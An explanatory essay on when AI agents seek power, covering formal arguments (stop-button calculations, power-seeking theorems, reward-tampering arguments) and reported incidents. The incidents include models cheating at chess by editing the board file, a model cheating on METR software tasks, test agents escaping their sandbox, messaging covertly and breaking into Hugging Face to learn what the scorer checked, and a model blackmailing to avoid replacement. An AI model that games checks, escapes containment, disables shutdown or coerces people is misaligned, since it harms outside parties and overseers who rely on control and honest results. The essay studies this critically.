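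The AlphaZero column is the most instructive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) presents AlphaZero as the archetype of an agent that chooses actions by their consequences, and it was stronger than any human at its games. But the paper also says that agency isn't risky in itself and becomes so when combined with other capabilities, such as deception or a system's awareness of its own situation, both of which AlphaZero lacks. In the last column, only the degree of each condition is in doubt, and incidents in 2026 have begun to provide evidence about this.

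### Two shorter lists

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI identifies dangerous systems by three properties. They have advanced capability, so they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. They also have strategic awareness, which means their model represents what they would gain from power over people.

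Strategic awareness is a more precise version of the first condition on the list above. An agent could know a great deal about people, such as how they like their medicines delivered, without representing what follows from controlling them. Carlsmith doesn't list an objective that nobody can read off as a separate condition because he deals with it in a later step. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) sets out the whole argument as six claims about the period up to 2070: such systems will be possible, people will have strong incentives to build them, aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people, this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe. The three properties only specify which systems the argument covers.

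Another scheme, now common in AI safety, classifies systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but it would be unlikely to escape human control because it could only drive.

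This scheme is convenient for designers because its three scales measure things they can limit. Generality corresponds roughly to the breadth of a system's model, intelligence to its capability, and autonomy to how far its actions reach and how long it works unsupervised. But the scheme leaves out the objective, so two agents could score the same on all three scales even if only one of them stops whenever an engineer asks.

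### How far ahead the agent looks

The grid with the stop button shows why the horizon matters. With a 0.1 chance of a press on each step while the button is live, a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount of d per step of delay, the five-step direct route and the seven-step detour through (1,3) are worth

direct: 0.9⁵ × d⁴ ≈ 0.59 d⁴

detour: 0.9 × d⁶ = 0.90 d⁶

Dividing both by d⁴ shows that the detour is worth more when 0.90 d² is greater than 0.59, or when d is greater than 0.81. The robot disables the button when d is 0.95 and goes straight to the goal when d is 0.75.

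If the person presses the button with probability p on each step, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 − p)². At one press in a hundred steps, the robot disables the button only if d is above 0.98, and at one in a thousand, only if d is above 0.998. So with a discount, it helps to press the button rarely. Doing so made no difference with the earlier planner, which counted only the chance of arrival and so in effect had a d of 1.

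A low discount protects less when the task is long, because the agent has more to lose. If the goal were 21 steps away and the detour still added two steps, the threshold would fall from 0.81 to 0.35. At a discount of 0.35, the agent would be comparing two extremely small numbers. A planner that calculates exactly would detect the difference between them, but a learner might never do so.

It also matters whether the goal ends with the trip. Suppose that the robot starts a new trip as soon as it arrives, that a press of the button retires it for good, and that disabling the button lasts for all later trips. With d at 0.8, just below the threshold, the values are:

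| | Direct route | Through (1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| One trip after another without end | 0.300 | 0.351 |

With the same discount in both cases, the robot leaves the button alone if it has one trip to make and disables it if it has many. Boudry's proposal to limit goals in time therefore has some merit here, although it fails for a patient robot.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

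On the grid, we know the robot's reward. Several researchers have tried to prove results about agents whose rewards we don't know. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021, and Thorstad examines it in detail.

Turner and colleagues consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each state has a reward and the agent always acts optimally. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average of the best results the agent could get from there, taken over many possible reward functions. In symbols,

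Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s onwards and γ is the discount. R(s), the reward for already being in s, is subtracted because power concerns only the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is.

The main idea is to count the reward assignments under which an optimal agent avoids being switched off. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or go to one of three rooms and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and an optimal agent stays on in the other 18. Staying on is optimal more often because three of the four final states are rooms, not because the rooms themselves are attractive.

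Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Since a switched-off agent usually has only one future, most shuffles favour staying on. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

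In an earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who formalized Omohundro's argument, an agent divides its resources among separate regions of the universe. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region and can gain elsewhere by using resources from it, every optimal strategy involves taking some. If the agent does care about the region, but by at most c, it still takes some when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

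### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts Turner and colleagues' mathematics but denies that it supports fears of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals, that such an agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues' proofs are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they fall far short of establishing the third claim.

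He also objects that the theorems leave out the people who design the agents. Designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them, so the fact that most shuffles might make an agent harmful doesn't show that a designed agent will be. In the regional model, designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live, and the agent would then move resources there. For the same reason, he rejects predicting a moral agent's behaviour by counting its options. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, but a decent person isn't likely to choose a bad option just because there are more of them.

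One of his arguments is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 30 states and there are still three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 30 out of 33 cases. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland.

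A defender could accept this, but then offering every agent a Dreamland would easily remove the danger. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, much as it values being switched off. But that reply assumes some knowledge of what the agent values, and the theorem was supposed to hold without it.

The Dreamland argument seriously weakens the idea that counting states can predict what a real system will do. Thorstad's appeal to designers is less secure. In the CoinRun experiments, people chose the right reward and the agent still learned to run past the coin, so choosing a reward does not determine the goal an agent learns. But the learned goal wasn't a random shuffle of the reward, since the agent ran to the place where the coin had always been. Learned goals seem to be partly shaped by the designer's choice and partly by chance, and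 neither the theorems nor Thorstad's reply describes how they are distributed.

Thorstad also objects that these models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't. An agent that understood human morality would know that cancelling the engineer's permissions was wrong by human standards. Whether that knowledge affected its actions would depend on its objective. Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions, and he says that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that the motivation will be missing.

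None of these objections applies to the robot on the grid, because its designer specified the reward and we can calculate that the robot gets more of it by disabling the button. The theorems are meant to show that such cases are typical, which is the part Thorstad disputes.

### When power-seeking can be predicted

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim. He drops the rewards attached to states and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. Because we don't know the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The distribution he draws from favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function and makes it practically certain that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

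In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. He proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first option. If the first option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

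The first of these results applies to survival. Destruction leaves an agent with only the lottery that follows from doing nothing. If the agent survives, it can still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others available too.

This result applies to the stop button if a trip that the robot cuts short counts as the same outcome as a trip that a person cuts short. After disabling the button, the robot can still end its trip wherever it likes, with any probability it likes, so it keeps every lottery it had before. If the two kinds of trip count as different outcomes, disabling the button makes the second kind impossible, and the result no longer applies. An agent that valued leaving the decision to stop to a person might then prefer to keep the button working.

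Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets the agent raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

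| Agent | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses A to protect itself from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent chooses B. We can't predict both choices by asking which option gives more power, so we need to know something about the agents' goals.

Tarsney thinks this problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would suit almost any goal, so the agent would have reason to pursue it unless pursuing it had serious downsides or the agent's prospects were already very good. If AI agents face many strong rivals, and seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives, he expects the theory to predict little about them. His results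 therefore make capability, the fifth condition, more important, because it affects whether we can predict that an agent would seek power as well as whether it would succeed.

He doesn't argue that the goals of real systems will be close to random, or that aligning them will be hard. Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. If a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each friend would have absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

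### Agents that interfere with their own reward

In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached a more alarming conclusion about one kind of agent, which learns from experience what brings reward and plans far ahead to get more of it. They argued informally from stated assumptions and did not give a mathematical proof.

Imagine that the hospital agent gets a reward of 1 whenever a ward's confirmation appears in a delivery log. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen: that it gets reward for delivering medicines, and that it gets reward for entries in the log. Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions, which apply to the hospital as follows:

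1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings. So it will think of both explanations.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what it could gain by finding out more. So it will consider a test.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended. So it takes the one about the log seriously.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little by the standards of either. One false entry in the log would be enough.
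5. With a rich enough set of actions, the agent can probably do whatever no theoretical argument rules out. So it probably has some way to take lasting control of the log.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win. Here the opponents are the staff who would try to restore the log.

The false entry brings a reward, so the agent concludes that its reward depends on the log. It then has reason to fill the log itself and to keep out anyone who might correct it. It can never be certain that its control of the log is secure, so it always has some use for more resources to protect that control. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent of this kind would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

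If the assumptions hold, the reasoning is hard to fault, and it doesn't depend on counting reward functions. It also implies that the problem would remain even if the reward formula were correct, because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and no past observation distinguishes the channel's signal from what the signal represents.

Several of the assumptions match conditions on the list. The first, second and sixth are about capability and the breadth of the model, and the fifth requires actions that reach beyond the task. The argument fails if the agent has no way to write to the log, either directly or through other people. It is also weaker if the agent plans only a few minutes ahead, because taking control of the log only brings a benefit later.

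The description of the agent is easier to dispute. MuZero would fit it well, because it learns to predict reward and searches for actions that lead to more. But many trained agents don't plan for reward. The CoinRun agent ran past its reward to reach the end of the level, and would presumably have ignored a log. An agent like that is still pursuing the wrong goal, but we can't work out which one from Cohen and colleagues' argument.

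### Does a capable system need a goal?

Everything so far assumes a system that pursues some goal. Before the study with apples and shields, its first author, Rohin Shah, had questioned whether very capable systems must pursue goals. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One uses minimax, and the other looks up each move in a huge table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. Given the new rules, minimax still plays perfectly, but the table keeps making lines of three and loses to any sensible opponent.

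Shah calls an agent goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve its goal. People use this method when they predict that an AI system will resist being switched off. Shah suspects that they sometimes use it only because they have no better way to predict a system they don't understand. If so, their ignorance should make them less confident, but they apply the method to extreme situations where it has never been tested.

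*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) argues that theorems about rational choice don't require an intelligent system to have goals. They show how a system with preferences should act to avoid certain losses, but a system can also have no preferences and simply do what its programmers built it to do. The paper proposes looking for other designs, such as one that carries out requests with enough common sense to know that people don't want it to stop them from changing their minds. A commenter suggested a program that answers questions without modelling the effects of its answers, so it couldn't plan to deceive anyone.

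Shah doesn't claim to know how to build such systems. He also expects superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. Wei Dai replied in the comments that goal-directed agents are already efficient, while any alternative has to be made both efficient and safe, and may end up resembling a goal-directed agent under competitive pressure. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and that he hoped developers could be convinced of this. Dai remained about equally pessimistic about both approaches.

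Other researchers hold that any general planner is dangerous, whether or not it learned anything. They expect a system that searches for the best plan to use any method that scores well on its written objective, including many that its programmer never imagined. Nobody knows how to write an objective about the real world that would still have good results when a planner optimizes it this thoroughly. Using a trained network to judge the plans doesn't solve this, because a strong search finds the unusual cases that the network misjudges, as the adversary did with KataGo. These researchers tend to worry more about systems that choose their actions by search or reinforcement learning than about language models that mostly imitate human writing.

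The A* robot that disabled its stop button had learned nothing, so those who argue that planning alone can make a system dangerous are right in principle. In practice, nobody has hand-written a model of a hospital good enough to plan with, and the general models that exist came from training. General planning therefore depends on learning for its model, even if the search and the objective are hand-written. A hand-written objective is also easier to correct than a learned one.

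Shah denies that a capable system must have a goal, while these researchers claim that a system with both a goal and general planning ability is dangerous. These claims could both be true, so Shah and the researchers disagree less than it seems. The risk then depends on which kind of system people will build.

### Keeping systems narrow

One way to avoid these conditions is to build separate AI services, an approach that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed as "comprehensive AI services". In Shah's sketch, one service spends an hour producing a plan, and another spends an hour carrying out the next step and then leaves instructions for whatever follows. Neither service pursues a goal beyond its own hour, though Shah points out that a service can still be goal-directed within that hour.

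Limiting the hospital's planning service to an hour of work keeps its horizon short only if the score also covers a short period. Suppose the service is scored at the end of the hour by a program that predicts deliveries over the next year. A plan that cancels the engineer's permissions would then score well, even though the service never works past the hour. Stockfish's evaluation function similarly estimates how the rest of a game will go. To keep the horizon short, the designers have to score the plan on something that is over soon, such as whether today's medicines arrived.

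Separate services can also do more in combination than their designers intended. Researchers have shown that people can split some harmful tasks into parts that each look harmless. A program may have broad abilities if it coordinates several narrow services, such as one that writes code, one that sends email and one that finds gaps in a rota.

The essayist Gwern Branwen raised an economic objection to narrow systems in 2016, before Drexler's proposal. He argued that agents will outcompete tools, which leave the acting to people, because having a person approve every step slows a system down and because an agent can improve its own results by choosing what to compute and what data to gather. Grey and Segerie draw on this argument and call the economic incentives for agents inexorable. They write that a tool sends a particular email, while an agent takes on a task such as raising customer satisfaction,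 and that customers will pay for the agent because that is what they want.

The claim that incentives will lead agents to replace tools is too strong. The argument for it doesn't measure how much more an agent earns than a tool once the cost of its failures is included. The losses at Knight Capital, whose software traded without anyone's approval, are the kind of cost that Shah hoped developers would take into account. Tools are also still used where the task is well defined. For example, nobody has replaced the route planner in a car with a general agent to get a better route. The argument is much more convincing for jobs like research or running a business, where people can't list the steps in advance.

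Where people do want a more general system, they can still limit its autonomy, its generality or its intelligence:

| What to limit | How | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can affect little | The agent can do less useful work, and the sandbox may have gaps |
| Generality | Filter the training data, or train the model to "unlearn" a subject | The model also loses harmless uses of that knowledge, and retraining can restore it |
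| Intelligence | Use a weaker model where the task doesn't need a strong one | Some tasks do need a strong one |

The evidence on limiting a model's generality is mixed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, and the model was over ten times more resistant to later attempts to teach it the subject than models with safeguards added after training. Methods that remove knowledge from a finished model have done worse. Testers have undone even the most resistant ones with several hundred steps of further training. Both results concern knowledge that a model can do without. Removing a computer-using agent's knowledge of computers, passwords and the people who manage them would be much harder, because its work depends on that knowledge.

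Withholding some of the five conditions therefore sacrifices more usefulness than withholding others. For carrying medicines along known corridors, the hospital loses almost nothing by using a planner whose model has no people in it. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to model people and be fairly capable. The hospital can still let it send offers without letting it log in to the permissions system, and score it on each contract as it is signed rather than on the year's results.

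## General-purpose agents given narrow tasks

People can give a narrow task to a general system. Stockfish can try to win a chess game only by choosing legal moves. A language model with access to a computer can receive the same goal in one English sentence, and it can then take any action the computer allows.

### Told to beat a chess engine

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told several language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. Fortune (2025) reports that the models entered their moves through a command line, which also accepts other commands. The models always played Black. They had a "scratchpad", a text box for working things out before a move, which let the researchers read some of their reasoning.

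Over hundreds of trials, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat at chess 37 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 11 per cent, but only o1-preview won any games that way, according to BGR. Both models tried without a hint, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them with extra prompts, according to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing*.

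In one game that o1-preview was losing to the chess engine Stockfish, it wrote that its task was to win against the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the board position, which gave it the advantage. Stockfish evaluated the altered position as it would any other and resigned.

In other attempts, agents ran Stockfish and copied its moves. These moves are all legal, so a referee watching only the board would notice nothing wrong. Stockfish can't cheat even in this mild way because its only options are chess moves, which don't include asking for help.

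The experiment made cheating tempting. Schneier's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* calls the task seemingly impossible, because Stockfish plays far better than any of the models. The instruction also asked for a win without saying it had to be fair, and o1-preview's reasoning relied on that gap. A person given an unwinnable game and a command line might also conclude that the puzzle was to find the loophole. So the percentages are weak evidence of how often these models would cheat at a task they could do honestly.

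The experiment is relevant to Broersen's claim that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the game. The claim holds for Stockfish, but o1-preview received its goal in words and applied them to files as well as to moves.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

A newer model cheated on tasks unrelated to chess. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

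METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on what METR does with such runs:

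| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see how the same runs can give such different results, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, the model has solved three of the remaining six tasks, which puts its horizon at 40 hours, but the estimate then depends on six tasks instead of ten.

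METR considers none of its three figures robust. The first may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The last credits the model with skill it didn't show. METR judged from other benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

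A general agent's score is harder to interpret than Stockfish's rating, because Stockfish can earn points only by playing chess. The agent's score measures how well it can satisfy the scorer, which it may do by cheating instead of doing the task. A hospital that counted its delivery agent's on-time deliveries would have to check how the agent had produced each record before trusting the total. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

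### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a target program and one weakness in it, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The company intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another.

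The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

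The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in November that the agents had stolen no critical data, as ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote before acting. METR bases its statements about what an agent believed or wanted on this reasoning and on what the agent did.

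### What the agents were looking for

The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags before they attacked Hugging Face. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They therefore looked for ways to make it appear that they had, or to interfere with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer on its servers.

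OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

METR had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
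| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 per cent of the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent for solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not check these classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. METR's reading fits the sequence of events better. An agent that has the right flag and has concluded that the honest route is impossible gains little from looking up a solution, but has a strong reason to find out what the scorer checks.

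Both accounts describe agents trying to complete a task, not to do damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the samples that METR checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. One noted this and carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. These transcripts contradict the Fortune article's suggestion that the models may not have considered their conduct cheating.

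Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a dataset. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI had already repaired the service that the agents used. Models in training had been leaving messages there since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. After the agents caused an outage in early July, engineers blocked one way of gaining control of the service, removed exposed login details and rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new way to reach the internet.

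A route planner with a wrong map repeats its mistake until somebody corrects the map, and MCAS could not search for a way around its repair. The agents' behaviour came back in a different form because they still had impossible tasks after their repair and could still search for other ways to pass. This did not require any agent to remember the first message board or resent its removal.

Training had probably encouraged the search. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased as training went on. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library gained access to the original and copied it. The agent received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. This is specification gaming, and it can teach an agent a general strategy of trying the surrounding software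 when the intended route is blocked.

OpenAI already had a system that monitors the written reasoning of its models, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Which of the five conditions were present

Here are the same five conditions that make a goal-directed learner dangerous, applied to Stockfish, o1-preview and the agents in the July incident:

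| | Stockfish | o1-preview playing chess | Agents in the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of people and itself | None | Could tell the game from the files that stored it | Included the scorer, other agents and the agent's own records |
| Actions beyond the task | None | Commands on one computer | Commands, then the internet and another company's servers |
| Objective about the world that nobody can read off | A win, as its developers defined it | An instruction in words, plus whatever training had added | The same, plus goals taken over from other agents |
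| Long horizon | To the end of the game | To the end of the game | Several days of work; anything longer is unproven |
| Capability | Far above human at chess | Enough to win some games by tampering | Enough to break into a company, but METR saw no general way past the scorer |

OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from meeting the second condition by blocking internet access, but the agents gained access anyway. The conditions are therefore not independent, because a capable agent with a broad model may find ways to expand the set of actions it can take. Improving a chess engine doesn't enable it to add to its list of actions.

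The evidence for a lasting goal is weak. Some agents passed their notes to successors, and others ran experiments whose results only other agents would see. Because the message board stored the notes, work could continue from one run to the next without a shared aim, even if each agent cared only about its current task. OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training in which models learn to work in teams, and believes they extended this to agents they were not supposed to contact.

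The July agents also only partly fit Omohundro's predictions. They gathered login details, computing resources and access to other systems, which is consistent with his argument about instrumental goals. Yet several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail. One still had much of its computing budget left and wrote that its own prospects might already be close to zero. If continuing to run matters only as a means to passing the test, an agent that expects to fail has little reason to protect itself. Some of these agents hesitated to give up their remaining budget, and other agents pressed them to go ahead.

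The agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test they were trying to pass. The test would be over within days, so the incident didn't require a horizon of years. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages that drew agents away from their goals. That combination may be rare, but similar behaviour also occurs outside it. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

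California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but made only 27 cases public. The figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claim. The complaint also alleges that an agent left its closed environment and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. It says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours.

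### Stories, leading tests and erratic agents

Boudry gives a less alarming explanation of such behaviour in his essay for Human Progress. His example is a test in which Anthropic's Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. An executive planned to replace it, and his emails revealed that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

Boudry argues that language models are very good at continuing stories, and that every detail of this story pointed towards blackmail. The agent's fictional colleagues even wrote about its replacement as if a friend were about to be executed. On this view, a model in a story about a rogue AI produces what a rogue AI would say, just as it would write romance in a romantic novel. Boudry adds that current agents are a "hot mess", meaning unpredictable and often incoherent, and that they have no stable hidden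 aim.

The idea that the model is continuing a story explains the blackmail test well. If the idea is right, the model's behaviour should change when the story changes, even if its goal and opportunities stay the same.

The explanation accounts for only part of the chess experiment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to be nudged into cheating, and o1-preview made no attempt to cheat in 63 per cent of its trials, which looks more erratic than determined. But when o1-preview did edit the file, it justified the edit by the wording of its task, and the edit won the game. Its instruction and its access to the command line are enough to explain that, without any story.

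METR's June measurement is harder to explain this way, because a software task with hidden tests has no villain and no threatened shutdown. A model that had learned in training that passing the tests brings reward would look for the hidden tests even without a plot to follow.

Some features of the July incident support Boudry. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", as machines do in science fiction. They got in each other's way, took orders from strangers and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Wolf recalled that some of their attacks looked clumsy. The test also invited attacks, since attacking software was the task. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that its customers get, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. The drop shows how much context matters, but it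 doesn't show that the agents were playing a part, because instructions to stay within bounds should also restrain an agent that is simply trying to do its job.

The tasks that agents discussed on the message board are better evidence. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

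(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with easier tasks had been trained on the same science fiction, but they could finish their work and stop. The agents with unsolved tasks had a reason to look for another way and the time to do it. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, similarly suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that.

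Boudry's denial that such agents are scheming holds up fairly well if "scheming" means scheming against people. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to deceive humans. Many did reason about how to deceive the scorer or get past automated security, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests of falsifying the agent's own record. However, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled them without their noticing.

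Erratic agents can still do serious harm, as hundreds of them did in July. Boudry accepts this practical point and thinks nobody should give today's agents unrestricted access to their email and bank account.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a leading prompt causes the behaviour, a more neutral prompt should stop it, but if training has taught agents to keep going whatever the consequences, developers have to change what training rewards. OpenAI has taken the second approach and now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It will be hard to confirm that this works. METR warned in June, before the break-in, that if later models showed far less visible misconduct, they might only have learned to avoid detection.
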